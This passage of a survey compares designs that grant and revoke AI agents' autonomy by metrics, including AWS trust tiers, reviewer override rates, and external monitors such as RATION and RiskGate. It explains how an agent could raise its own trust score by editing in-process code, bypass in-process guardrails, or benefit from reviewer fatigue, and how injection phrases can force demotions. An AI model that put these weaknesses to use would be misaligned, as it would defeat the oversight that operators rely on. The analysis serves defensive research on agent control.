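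The gateway sits outside the agent and reliably enforces the tier in the trust record, but that tier depends on scores that come partly from the agent's statements and from code in its process. An agent able to modify that code could raise its own score, and the gateway would then enforce a tier the agent hadn't earned. This is an inference from the architecture; AWS reports no such case.

AWS keeps the trust record in DynamoDB, its database service, and doesn't specify which components may write to it. *The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) proposes stricter rules but doesn't test them in a deployment. Only a human can raise an agent's trust level, a fixed program lowers it, and the agent can't write to the record. Each skill has a separate trust level, so good work on invoices doesn't give an agent more freedom to issue refunds.

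Some of the in-process checks could move outside the process. In June 2026, AWS announced in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* that the gateway could screen for harmful content and sensitive information. According to AWS's product documentation, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, policies can now use a prompt-attack score. They can also depend on earlier actions in the same session, for example to require an approval before a transfer or to keep total spending under a budget.

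*AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) describes Greenlight, a newer AWS product released in preview on December 1, 2026. Customers write rules for an agent, and Greenlight proves mathematically that the agent can't break them. It doesn't use a trust score, and an agent can't loosen these limits by inflating its reports of its own performance. But a proof that an agent never refunds more than $500 doesn't show that its $400 refunds are correct, so someone still has to measure whether they are.

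### Harms caused by demotion

Demotion is usually the safe response to a problem, and AWS treats it that way, but automatic demotion can also cause damage. The post hardly discusses this damage, so most of what follows is inference from the published rules.

False positives are one source of damage. The filter matches text against known injection phrases, so it will also catch harmless text, such as the phrases an agent has to quote when it files security reports. A single match blocks the call and lowers the agent's trust, and under the tier rules a detected injection means demotion. If harmless text sets off the filter once in 1,000 calls, an agent making 500 calls a day is demoted every other day on average.

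Demotion can also leave a task half done. For example, an agent moving a customer to a new phone plan might cancel the old plan and then be demoted because its score drops. The gateway would refuse the call that starts the new plan, leaving the customer without one. The agent couldn't restore the old plan either, because that also requires writing. AWS has the system record the state before each action, which would let an operator repair the damage, but AWS doesn't specify what happens to tasks under way when a demotion takes effect.

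Letting the agent finish is also risky, since a hijacked agent would complete the attacker's task. A sensible rule might delay a demotion for slowly falling accuracy until the current task reaches a safe stopping point, but apply a demotion for a suspected hijacking immediately.

Operators can test in advance whether withdrawing an agent's permission stops its work. Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, recommends a drill in which an employee gives a test agent several harmless changes to make, including a queued account update and a pending message to a vendor, and withdraws permission halfway through. Someone then checks independently whether the queued actions stopped and any delegated tasks ended. AWS addresses part of this problem by giving an action passed from one agent to another the lowest tier of any agent in the chain. That should stop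 a delegated agent's next call, but not a change already waiting inside another system.

Outsiders may be able to trigger a demotion on purpose. For example, a customer could paste a well-known injection phrase into a support ticket. If the agent copies the phrase into a tool call, perhaps while writing a summary, it loses its permissions even though it hasn't obeyed the phrase. Repeating this could keep the agent in a low tier and send all its work back to people. Overloaded reviewers might then approve a harmful request that they would otherwise have caught.

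*AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes an authorization system that restricts an agent's access as its trust score falls. The score starts at 0.8, and each anomaly, including any call the system denies, multiplies it by 0.7. Successive anomalies lower it to 0.56, 0.39, and then 0.27. The agent loses write access after the second anomaly and all access after the third. Each normal outcome closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so the agent needs 79 of them to get from 0.56 back to 0.8.

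In the sample policy for a bank, sending money requires a trust score of at least 0.8. Under these rules, one planted instruction that leads to one denied call would stop the agent from making payments. If the agent then tried twice to make a legitimate payment, the system would deny both attempts because the trust score was too low, count them as anomalies and shut the agent out completely.

Suresh and Gao didn't test attacks of this kind, but they measured how much work agents completed under ordinary injection attacks. On the AgentDojo benchmark, their system cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 from 33% to zero, and its penalties barely reduced the share of users' tasks the agent completed (75.0%, compared with 75.7% without the system). But the attackers in that benchmark were trying to hijack the agent, and only getting it demoted would be easier. One remedy is to block every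 suspicious call but lower the trust score only when the agent has acted on the planted text.

### The Kubernetes ladder and the Agentic Trust Framework

AIP's *Agent Graduation Ladder* describes a similar system for agents that manage Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a cluster of machines. It relies on graded verdicts instead of a composite score. An engineer marks each of the agent's diagnoses as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and accuracy over the last 50 verdicts is

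(correct + 0.5 × partly correct) / reviewed.

The design has five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, Observer, the agent's proposals are graded but never carried out. At the next two, Advisor and Supervised, a human approves every action. At the top two, Trusted and Autonomous, a policy check replaces human approval. Promotion to Trusted requires 50 completed actions and an accuracy of 0.92. An agent with 7 correct diagnoses, 2 partly correct and 1 incorrect has an accuracy of 0.80, which is too low. An administrator can also set a ceiling for any resource, so that even a Trusted agent needs approval to act on that resource.

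AIP separates the decision to approve an action from the assessment of the agent's diagnosis, while AWS's rejection rate combines them. The on-call engineer may approve an action because the emergency is real, even if the diagnosis is slightly wrong. Another engineer can grade the diagnosis later, without that pressure, and only this grade affects the agent's level. The agent can submit requests but can't write to its own trust record.

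AIP applies its margin to demotion rather than promotion, as AWS does, and demotes an agent only when its accuracy is more than 0.02 below the minimum for its level. With 50 verdicts, 0.02 is a single wrong answer, so the margin does little to stop an agent from flipping between levels. AIP's own example of a demotion doesn't quite follow its rules. A model update cuts a Trusted agent's accuracy to 0.82 and the agent drops to Supervised, but Supervised requires 0.85, or 0.83 with the margin.

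A demoted agent can still finish actions it has already started. The greater weakness is that the design relies on reviewers to supply enough verdicts. The agent in the example collects 52 in six months, so its window of 50 verdicts covers nearly half a year. Requests that nobody grades within seven days drop out of the calculation, and if reviewers stop grading altogether, a failing agent keeps its autonomy level.

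*The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), from an industry body called the Cloud Security Alliance, relies more on human approval and minimum waiting periods than AWS's design does. It sets out four levels, named Intern, Junior, Senior and Principal. An agent spends at least two weeks as an Intern, four as a Junior and eight as a Senior. Each promotion also requires a performance record, security checks, evidence of business value, no critical incidents, and sign-off by named people. AWS doesn't mention human sign-off, so its agents can apparently be promoted on their scores alone.

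The framework is much less specific about demotion. Any significant incident automatically demotes a Principal agent, but no metric has a demotion threshold, so a slow decline without an incident might never lead to demotion. A Junior agent qualifies for promotion when people accept more than 95% of its recommendations. The Alliance names approval fatigue as a risk at this level, and reviewers who approve recommendations because they are tired would raise the agent's acceptance rate.

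### Evidence from deployments

AWS reports no results from any deployment of its design, and AIP's walkthrough is a constructed example. The Alliance describes one unnamed healthcare IT team that promoted an agent from Intern to Junior. By the end of the first month, staff were approving more than 95% of its recommendations without changes. The case had no comparison group. It also includes no demotion, so it provides no evidence on whether automatic demotion works.

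The closest real system is at Delta Air Lines. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026) reports that Delta built a switch at its gateway that cuts off traffic to an agent within seconds if the agent's evaluation scores cross a threshold. HeadTopics' Korean news summary *AWS 재인벤트 2026, 델타항공과 콕스 오토모티브 AI 안전 시스템 공개* (2026) adds that the system sends an alert at a first threshold and cuts off traffic at a lower one. The switch stops an agent completely instead of moving it down a tier, and Delta's agents still work under human supervision. Neither article reports how often the switch has fired or how many of those cut-offs were false alarms.

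AWS also has a commercial interest in the design, because it sells the gateway, the policy engine, the database and the evaluation tools. It made the policy engine generally available in March 2026, according to its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). AWS charges for policy evaluations by use, so every tool call an agent makes through the gateway can bring in revenue. It tells public agencies, however, that most production systems stay at supervised autonomy, below the top tier, for a long time.

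## The Digital Apprentice and the override rate

AWS's design can apparently promote an agent on its scores alone. *The Digital Apprentice*, a June 2026 paper by Travis Weber and Rohit Taneja of the company Pheo, requires a person's consent for every promotion but makes demotion automatic. Its main measure of performance is the override rate, which it calls the correction rate, so the design depends heavily on how carefully people check the agent's work.

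### Promotion by consent, demotion without it

The agent learns from one professional's work, and each of its skills has its own level of autonomy, as in *The Agentic Company OS*. A skill is in one of four states:

| State | What the agent may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0, observe-only | Observes people at work and produces no output | Works as usual |
| L0, sandbox | Drafts outputs in isolation | Reviews every output before it takes effect |
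| L1, draft | Produces outputs intended for use | Approves outputs before they have outside effects |
| L2, autonomous | Performs the skill independently, under monitoring | Steps in only for exceptions |

A skill enters the sandbox once the agent has observed a set number of sessions and a person agrees. Every later promotion also requires evidence, which comes from windows of N consecutive outputs. With ρ(W) again standing for the correction rate in window W, a skill qualifies in window Wₜ if it meets these conditions:

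- ρ(Wₜ) < ρ(Wₜ₋₃): people corrected a smaller share of outputs than three windows earlier.
- ρ(Wₜ) ≤ τ_corr: the correction rate is no higher than a fixed limit.
- (1/|Wₜ|) · Σ 1[Q(x) ≥ τ] ≥ p: at least a share p of the outputs reach an acceptable score τ from an automatic quality scorer Q. This condition applies only where the operator has a validated scorer.
- H_auth = 1: a person has explicitly authorized the promotion, and the system has recorded it.

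Weber and Taneja don't give values for the window size or the limits. Suppose the window is 50 outputs and the limit is 8%, and people correct 9, 6, 5 and 3 outputs in four successive windows. The rate in the fourth window is 6%, which is under the limit and well below the first window's 18%, so a person may promote the skill after 200 outputs. Read literally, the first condition also blocks a skill that has never needed a correction, because its rate can't fall below zero.

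The system demotes a skill without needing anyone's agreement when ρ(W) exceeds a limit ρ_demote, or when the agent's uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs exceeds a limit u_max. To regain autonomy for that skill, the agent has to meet all the promotion conditions again, including fresh consent.

Some evidence supports requiring consent for promotions, because people seem to take occasional, larger decisions more seriously than routine ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, but only 3% of its individual permission requests. The comparison is loose, since a user may reject a sound plan as a matter of taste.

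However, consent adds little protection if the person giving it relies on a misleading correction rate. In a small practice, the person who authorizes the promotion may also be the reviewer who has stopped checking the agent's work.

At L2, as at the top tiers of other designs, people make few corrections, so demotion depends mainly on the uncertainty limit and the automatic scorer. If the agent is confidently wrong about a familiar kind of request, the uncertainty limit won't help.

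Reviewers do most of the measuring in this design, and control software called ADAPT keeps the record and decides whether to demote a skill. Weber and Taneja don't describe what would stop a demoted skill from acting.

### The pilot

The pilot tested how the system produces and scores outputs. A Qwen language model answered 40 to 60 prompts in each arm, and a Gemma model scored the answers from 0 to 1 on six qualities, including fit with the professional's method, actionability and respect for safety limits. The mean score was 0.717 with plain retrieval from the professional's documents and 0.957 after onboarding, which turns those documents into explicit guidance on method and style.

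Weber and Taneja then changed the topic of the requests to simulate drift. The mean fell to 0.930 and the actionability score to 0.770. In response, the system changed its "policy", here meaning its way of generating answers, and began merging several candidate answers into one. The mean returned to 0.957, and actionability recovered to 0.905.

The paper includes no significance tests or confidence intervals, so a change of 0.027 on a few dozen prompts could be noise. The scores are one model's ratings of another model's answers, before any human check. The results are weak evidence that a scorer can detect drift and that a different way of generating answers can repair it. They include no correction rates or demotions, so they don't show that demotion prevented any harm.

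### How the rate can improve while the agent gets worse

A low correction rate is ambiguous, as Weber and Taneja acknowledge, and a simple model shows how badly it can mislead. Suppose the agent errs at rate e, and reviewers catch a share d of its errors but also wrongly reject a share f of its correct work. The override rate is then

r = ed + (1 − e)f.

Suppose f is zero. If 10% of outputs are wrong and reviewers catch 90% of the errors, the override rate is 9%. If the agent gets worse, so that 25% of outputs are wrong, and tired reviewers catch only 30% of the errors, the rate falls to 7.5%. This looks like an improvement, but uncaught errors have risen from 1% to 17.5% of all outputs. With a promotion limit of 8%, the agent would pass only in the second case.

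The override rate is more useful when reviewers are consistently poor than when they get worse over time. If reviewers had caught 30% of errors all along, the same decline in the agent's performance would have raised the rate from 3% to 7.5%, exceeding a demotion limit of 5%.

The promotion rule makes this worse because it checks for a falling correction rate. Suppose an agent's error rate stays at 10% over four windows, while the share of errors its reviewers catch falls from 90% to 70%, 50% and 30%. The correction rate falls from 9% to 3%, which the system records as improvement by the agent even though the drop comes from reviewer fatigue. The competence-aware robots that learn from overrides have a similar weakness.

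Wrongful rejections also make the override rate less sensitive to errors. When e rises by one percentage point, r rises by only d − f points. If reviewers reject good and bad work equally often, d equals f and the override rate contains no information about errors.

Careless approvals can also teach the agent to make mistakes. ADAPT stores each human acceptance or correction as an example to steer later outputs. These examples have a weight of 1.0, while the automatic scorer's preferences had a weight of 0.35 in the pilot. When a reviewer accepts an output that contains an error, the correction rate falls and ADAPT uses that output as an example to follow.

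### How carefully people review agents' requests

Anthropic measured d directly in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the agent's error rate stayed constant and f were zero, that difference alone would cut the override rate by about 70%.

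The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than developers who had something to lose. Anthropic also published the result to support a product change that replaces most of these prompts with a classifier. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline during a session.

People did better in an experiment that used everyday tasks and participants from outside the software industry (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). One group of 34 people approved or refused each of an agent's 18 actions in a simulated day. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and 5.9% of the actions the task required. Overreach isn't quite the same as error, so these figures are only rough values for d and f.

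Refusal rates varied widely between actions. About 79% of the group refused to let the agent announce publicly that the user was traveling, but only 12% refused to let it call the airport without being asked.

The table applies the formula to these figures, assuming that Anthropic's testers rejected no correct work:

| Reviewers | d | f | Override rate at 10% errors | Override rate at 20% errors |
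|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewers in the example above | 90% | 0% | 9% | 18% |
| Yan's participants | 59.6% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 16.6% |
| Anthropic's testers, early in a session | 17% | 0% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 prompts | 5% | 0% | 0.5% | 1% |

If users behaved like Yan's participants and the error rate were 10%, nearly half of their overrides would reject correct work. If they behaved like Anthropic's testers late in a session, doubling the error rate would add one correction in every 200 outputs, too few for any monitor with a window of 50 to detect.

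Reviewers on real projects also became more approving over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. From the first tenth of reviews to the last, the share that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments per review fell by 22%.

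Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the study didn't measure code quality, and the agents received updates during those months, so reviewers may have had good reason to trust the agents more.

Claude Code's approval rate is ambiguous in the same way. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites a rate of 93%, and Anthropic's more recent figure is 97%. If the figures are comparable, the rise could mean that Claude Code is making fewer bad requests or that users are reading less before they approve.

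Surveys suggest that the explanation is at least partly that people read less. Of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate their own diligence, so the true figures may be worse.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny. If that holds generally, the override rate becomes less reliable as agents are given more autonomy.

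Paying more attention to prompts wouldn't be enough to solve the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned prompts off or approved everything automatically, but in 31 the prompt didn't contain enough information for a sound decision. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine and gives no information about the code inside.

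In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an agent's work. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, even though they caught far more defects on some than on others.

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, told The Register that people who approve a high volume of agents' actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job", according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. He compared them to nurses who stop responding to alarms after weeks of false ones. Clubic, a French technology site, reports that people at Amazon still make decisions, but the company tries to spare them the rapid, repetitive ones.

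Brandwine argues from experience rather than data, and his employer, Amazon, sells the automated policies he prefers. His argument also counts against part of Amazon's graduated autonomy design, which caps an agent's safety score based on how often operators reject its proposals.

### Checking the reviewers

Weber and Taneja recommend seeded checks on reviewers, in which the system inserts a known error into the queue to see whether anyone catches it. But the promotion rule doesn't use the results, so a skill could qualify for promotion even if its reviewers failed every check.

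*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* gives such checks more weight. It proposes that a bank may classify an agent as human-approved only with evidence that the approvals are substantive. The evidence includes how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and how many seeded errors they catch. Seeded errors are proposals that are materially wrong but harmless, and the system intercepts them before they take effect.

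Seeded checks address the problem directly because they measure d. If an operator also estimates f, perhaps by having someone re-examine rejected work, the formula gives the true error rate:

e = (r − f) / (d − f).

In the earlier example, an override rate of 7.5% with d at 30% and f at zero gives an error rate of 25%, which shows that this agent is the worse one.

Getting enough checks is difficult in practice. If a reviewer catches 6 of 20 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from about 12% to 54%, so the agent's error rate could be anywhere from 14% to 63%. Estimating d to within 10 percentage points takes about 80 seeded errors. At two a week, that is 40 weeks, and the reviewer's attention may have changed by then. Pooling results from several reviewers gives an estimate sooner but can hide a reviewer who approves everything.

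Seeded errors must also be as hard to spot as the agent's real ones. If reviewers catch 90% of the seeded errors but only 30% of the real ones, an override rate of 7.5% gives an estimated error rate of 8.3% under the formula, when the true rate is 25%. The check would then wrongly seem to confirm the override rate. In a system like ADAPT, the operator also has to exclude seeded errors from the correction rate and the stored examples, or the agent would learn to repeat the ones reviewers miss.

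Review time is easier to collect but harder to interpret. In the records that Yu and colleagues studied, the median time between a submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours even as the number of comments fell, probably because the work waited longer in a queue. A system would need to time active reading instead, and even that is ambiguous. Three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people who checked a detailed log of an agent's steps missed small but important errors, and that a better display helped them find errors faster. Faster review can therefore be better. Time is most useful for showing that a review was not careful, for instance when someone approves a 40-line database query in one second.

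The wording of reviewers' comments is no better as a warning sign. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up using the same GitHub data, found that four standard measures of wording, including vocabulary range and technical detail, stayed flat while approvals rose.

Edit and rejection rates can't settle the matter either, because they are forms of the override rate and share its ambiguity.

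*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* acknowledges several of these gaps. The thresholds that separate careful from reflexive approval still need testing in the field, and nobody knows whether how people perform on seeded checks predicts how they respond to unusual cases in real operations. It also calls for labor protections, because an employer could use the checks to punish staff for failing at a task that few people can sustain.

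It also lists sampled review quality among the evidence, and this may be the most practical remedy. An expert thoroughly checks a random sample of outputs that reviewers have already approved. In the example with the careful reviewers, about 1% of approved outputs are wrong, so a sample of 50 would usually contain one error or none. In the example with the tired reviewers, 19% are wrong, so the same sample would contain about nine. Sampling takes far fewer cases than seeded checks and uses the agent's real mistakes. It also works at L2, where there may be no first reviewer to test, but it requires an expert with time to check each case properly.

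## Monitors placed outside the agent: RATION and RiskGate

Few operators have enough expert time to sample an agent's work thoroughly, but software outside the agent can check every action before it happens. *RATION*, published in October 2026 by researchers at the AI search company Perplexity and at Purdue and Rutgers universities, describes a monitor of this kind. It checks and counts the tool calls the agent proposes, without relying on the agent's own reports of its confidence or success.

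### One task under RATION

The rules come from the user's request and from similar past tasks. Before the agent starts, a language model extracts any limits stated in the request, such as the address an email may go to or the largest permitted payment. It also matches the request to a category of past tasks, which supplies a list of permitted tools and three thresholds: one for all tool calls, one for "write" calls (those that change data or contact an outside party), and one for tokens, the units of text a model processes. Each threshold is the 95th percentile of past attack-free runs. Once the task begins, ordinary code applies the rules.

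In the paper's running example, a user asks an agent to process a quote and send an acknowledgement to one address. The quote contains planted instructions to email an outside auditor and add the auditor to the system. Suppose the threshold for write calls is four.

1. The agent proposes the email to the auditor. The monitor compares the recipient with the permitted address, blocks the call and tells the agent which rule it broke.
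2. The agent later proposes adding the auditor. No stated limit covers this and the tool is on the list, but it would be the fifth write call. The monitor holds it and tells the agent to re-read the user's request and to propose the call again only if the task needs it.
3. The monitor raises the threshold by half, from four to six.
4. The agent drops the call and finishes the task. If it had proposed the call again, the monitor would have let it through.

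The threshold grows because the running count of write calls never falls. With a fixed threshold of four, the monitor would hold every write call after the fourth, effectively banning them. That would be too strict for a limit that about one ordinary task in twenty exceeds. With the growing threshold, the monitor holds only the 5th, 7th, 10th and 14th write calls.

An agent that insists every time can make 40 write calls, ten times the original threshold, after only six holds. The thresholds slow an agent down and make it reconsider, but the agent still decides whether to proceed. It cannot override limits stated by the user. If the user allowed two emails, the monitor blocks the third however often the agent proposes it.

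The monitor counts tool calls itself but takes token figures from the agent's reported usage, so even this design isn't fully independent of the agent.

### RATION's results

The evaluation used four benchmarks of prompt-injection attacks. Each cell gives the percentage without RATION, then with it:

| Benchmark (model) | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
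|---|---|---|---|
| DTap (GPT-5.4) | 38.7 → 16.5 | 65.7 → 69.1 | 80.7 → 80.4 |
| AgentDyn (GPT-4.1) | 53.7 → 1.4 | 55.1 → 57.3 | 68.3 → 63.3 |
| AgentDojo (GPT-4.1) | 62.5 → 0.0 | 58.2 → 76.9 | 86.0 → 83.6 |
| ASB (GPT-4.1) | 46.8 → 0.0 | 47.5 → 59.0 | 77.8 → 80.0 |

The near-zero rates all come from the older GPT-4.1. GPT-5.4 resisted almost every attack on AgentDyn and AgentDojo without any defence, so those two rows mainly show how well RATION protects a vulnerable model. DTap is a better guide to how well it protects newer models, and about one in six attacks there still succeeded. The rate was about one in three on DTap's coding tasks, possibly because a tool that accepts free-form commands gives the monitor little structure to check.

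Most of RATION's reduction in successful attacks came from its fixed rules. On AgentDyn, the stated limits and the tool list together cut successful attacks from 53.7% to 5.9%. Adding the cumulative thresholds lowered the rate to 1.4%, but tasks completed under attack also fell, from 63.6% to 57.3%. On DTap's telecom tasks, the thresholds didn't change the attack success rate. These results are fairly weak support for the thresholds, the part of RATION most like demoting an agent based on its metrics.

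A smaller test used 30 web tasks with no attacker. In 12 of them, the page the agent needed returned a "not found" error, and an unprotected agent did something unsafe in 10, typically probing parts of the site the user hadn't mentioned. In the other 18, the site refused requests that came too fast, and the unprotected agent did something unsafe in 2. With RATION, the agent did nothing unsafe in any of the 30 tasks. The sample is small, but filters for malicious text aren't designed to catch these failures.

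### RiskGate

RATION judges an agent against past runs of similar tasks, and it starts afresh with each task. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, are concerned with changes over a longer period, in which an agent stays within its permissions but its behaviour drifts until it is unsafe. Their design, RiskGate, published in April 2026, allows an action x only if

S(x) ≥ U(x) + SB(x) + RG(x) + ε.

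S is the agent's "capacity", and ε is a safety margin. RiskGate estimates S mainly as the probability that the action fits the agent's normal behaviour, so it measures how usual an action is, which isn't the same as how likely it is to be right. The other three terms add up to an estimate of the risk that nobody can observe in a single action:

- **U, uncertainty:** how far the agent's recent behaviour has drifted from a reference period.
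- **SB, structural bias:** how unequally the system treats different groups of people, for example by blocking one group's transactions more often.
- **RG, reality gap:** the difference between how an action looks alone and what it means in a sequence. One transfer of $4,800 looks normal, but five in a row to the same destination may be an attempt to avoid a reporting limit.

For U, RiskGate compares the mix of the last 200 tool calls with the reference mix, using a standard measure called KL divergence:

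D = Σ p(k) · log₂(p(k)/q(k)),

where p(k) is the recent share of calls of type k and q(k) is the reference share. Suppose 10% of an agent's calls are normally writes and the rest are reads. RiskGate's default setting allows false alarms in 0.5% of windows, which puts the limit at about 0.03 bits. The agent passes that limit at about 34 writes in 200 calls, compared with the usual 20. If its share of writes jumped to 30% overnight, the expected count would take 70 calls to get there.

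This measure reacts to any change in the mix, so a harmless new type of task also triggers it. It doesn't react if the agent makes the same kinds of call as before but with worse arguments.

In the implementation, the sum becomes a weighted index of how far the agent is from its limits on drift (50%), bias (30%) and stability (20%). A separate yes-or-no check tests for suspicious sequences. In Marín and Chaudhary's worked example of split transfers, the index stays healthy throughout, and only the sequence check blocks the last transfer.

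RiskGate also projects the index forward to warn when it will reach zero. An index of 0.6 that falls by 0.017 a second will reach zero in about 35 seconds. This forecast can overestimate the time left, although Marín and Chaudhary call it conservative. If the drift margin is −0.2 while the other two are 0.8 and 0.9, the index is still 0.32, so the forecast can show time remaining after the agent has already broken the drift limit. RiskGate needs its separate check on each limit to catch such cases.

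When the index gets too low, an automatic controller tightens the limits, and if it can't tighten them further, it stops the agent. The controller can never loosen the limits, whereas RATION loosens a threshold after every hold. This one-way rule prevents an attacker from getting the controller to loosen the limits, but the effects of a false alarm last until a person steps in.

One component of RiskGate learns where to set the drift limits. It penalises a false alarm twice as heavily as a missed anomaly, which favours looser limits, although Marín and Chaudhary present this weighting as cautious. The component learns from whether past alarms were correct, which fraud investigations may take months to establish.

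RiskGate is a Python library. Marín and Chaudhary suggest running it as a layer on top of a commercial agent platform, but leave that to future work. A library can run in a separate service or inside the agent's process, so whether the gate is outside the agent depends on who installs it and how. Marín and Chaudhary map the design onto published lists of agent failures and work through two scenarios on paper, which shows what RiskGate is meant to catch. They report no measured evaluation, so the paper doesn't show how often RiskGate would catch those failures.

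### Exact rules about personal data

Some rules about sequences are exact, and software can check them without estimating risk. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, June 2026) presents four such rules based on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. An agent needs consent before it processes data for purposes such as marketing, may use data only for declared purposes, may use only the data a purpose requires, and may not disclose a person's data after that person has asked for it to be erased.

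In one test, a customer tells a shopping agent that they agreed to marketing yesterday and asks to be signed up. The monitor looks for a consent record made by the application itself, finds none, and blocks the marketing email. Presidio, Microsoft's tool for detecting personal data, let through 98% of such consent violations on the same agent because it examines each message without a record of what came before.

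The monitor let no violations through in 1,600 attack dialogues when the software that labels personal data made no mistakes. Kahani and colleagues note that this tests the logic of the rules and doesn't guarantee the same result in deployment. When the labeller missed each type of data 10% of the time, up to 12% of violations got through, depending on the rule and the agent. When it missed each type half the time, up to 60% did. As with the proofs in AWS's Greenlight, an agent that keeps to the rules can still get the task wrong.

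### The case for self-monitoring

Mavračić, in *Governing AI that actually listens*, argues that rules should travel with the agent and apply at the moment of decision. For example, a medical device may have to decide at 2 a.m. whether to give a patient insulin. The agent has the live context, including the quality of its sensor data and its own confidence, but by the time a human reviewer finishes a checklist, the patient's condition has changed. Mavračić adds that no central platform can keep up with thousands of agents that run on different devices and across borders, some of which start other agents.

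*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) adds that an agent can detect conditions its actions may not reveal, such as uncertainty, degraded tools, corrupted memory or conflicting policies. An agent unsure which of two readings of an instruction is right may make the same tool call as one that is sure. If it notices its doubt, it can hold back before an outside monitor has anything to measure. But the paper also concludes that a compromised or drifting agent can't be the only authority over its own limits.

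A self-monitoring agent has access to its own uncertainty, which an outside monitor can't easily match. The value of that access depends on how accurately the agent judges its uncertainty, and the stronger agent in *CURA* never declared failure. The argument from speed applies more to distant monitors than to separate ones, since an insulin device could run its checks on a second processor beside the agent. Mavračić's article is an opinion piece and contains no measurements on these points.

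### The case for separation

In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (March 2026), Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy object to guardrails that are part of an agent's code, run in its process and operate under its authority. An agent that can write code can, in principle, write code that gets around them. Even if it can't, nobody can audit, update or enforce the guardrails independently of the agent. Kaptein and his colleagues describe such guardrails as self-regulation that may be useful, but not as governance.

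They also distinguish voluntary compliance, in which the agent asks a policy engine for permission but could skip this step, from enforced compliance, in which no action can run without passing through the engine. *AgentKernel* (2026), which proposes a rival system, applies a similar test to Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. The toolkit runs in the same process as the agent and shares its memory, so it can't guarantee that the agent won't bypass it.

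By this standard, several monitors are not separate from the agent, even though they ignore its account of itself. Kahani and colleagues' monitor runs in the agent's process, and RiskGate may too. Kaptein and Khan's paper uses as its example a policy engine from Kyvvu, the company they work for. Agents call that engine before each step, so its protection depends on whether they could skip the call.

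How much this matters depends on what the agent can do. A coding agent with a command line might be able to alter a check that runs in its own process, but an agent limited to five fixed tools has no obvious way to do so.

### What each can observe

An outside monitor can compare an agent with its own past and with other agents. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a bank that must keep its advisers' confidential deal information away from its traders. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. A monitor that follows both agents can detect the breach, which neither agent could detect from its own record because each stayed within its own permissions.

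The agent can access its plan and any doubts it registers, but the monitor has only calls and results. A monitor could prompt the agent to report its confidence, but would then rely on a self-report again.

### Delay and cost

Simple rules are fast wherever they run. Kahani and colleagues' monitor added a median of 1.8 microseconds per event, while a single call to a language model or tool takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Self-monitoring that asks the model to review each action needs another model call every time, so it will usually be slower than checking simple rules. A monitor on a distant server adds network delay, which may be too long for a device that must act within a fraction of a second.

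RATION's overhead analysis measures token use but not running time. Token use rose by 33% on DTap's telecom tasks, 53% on AgentDojo and 6% on ASB. The increase comes from reading the request beforehand and from extra turns after the monitor intervenes. An operator must also collect records of past runs, and with poor records the agent completes fewer ordinary tasks. When the researchers built ASB's rules from artificial tasks instead of real past requests, the completion rate fell from 80% to 48%.

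### When the agent is compromised

An attacker who takes over an agent with planted text can also instruct it to report high confidence and carry on, so a self-check can fail when the operator needs it most. A separate monitor still applies its fixed rules. In the quote example, RATION blocks the email to the auditor regardless of the agent's own assessment. The holds are less dependable, because a hijacked agent can propose the call again. An agent that can run code may also bypass the monitor, as it could bypass AWS's gateway, so Kaptein and colleagues recommend restricting or isolating code execution in high-risk uses.

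The monitor can fail too. A compromised policy engine could approve forbidden actions for every agent that depends on it. If the engine goes down, the operator has to choose between stopping all agents and letting them run unchecked. Where regulation requires guarantees, Kaptein and colleagues accept only stopping the agents. In RATION, by contrast, if the language model that reads the request fails twice to choose a valid task category, the agent starts with every tool permitted, the loosest thresholds and none of the user's stated limits.

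Some operators use a second agent as the monitor. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites a warning that this can turn into self-approval if agents can approve one another's requests. An agent could then send its request to another agent that it can influence.

### Failures that both share

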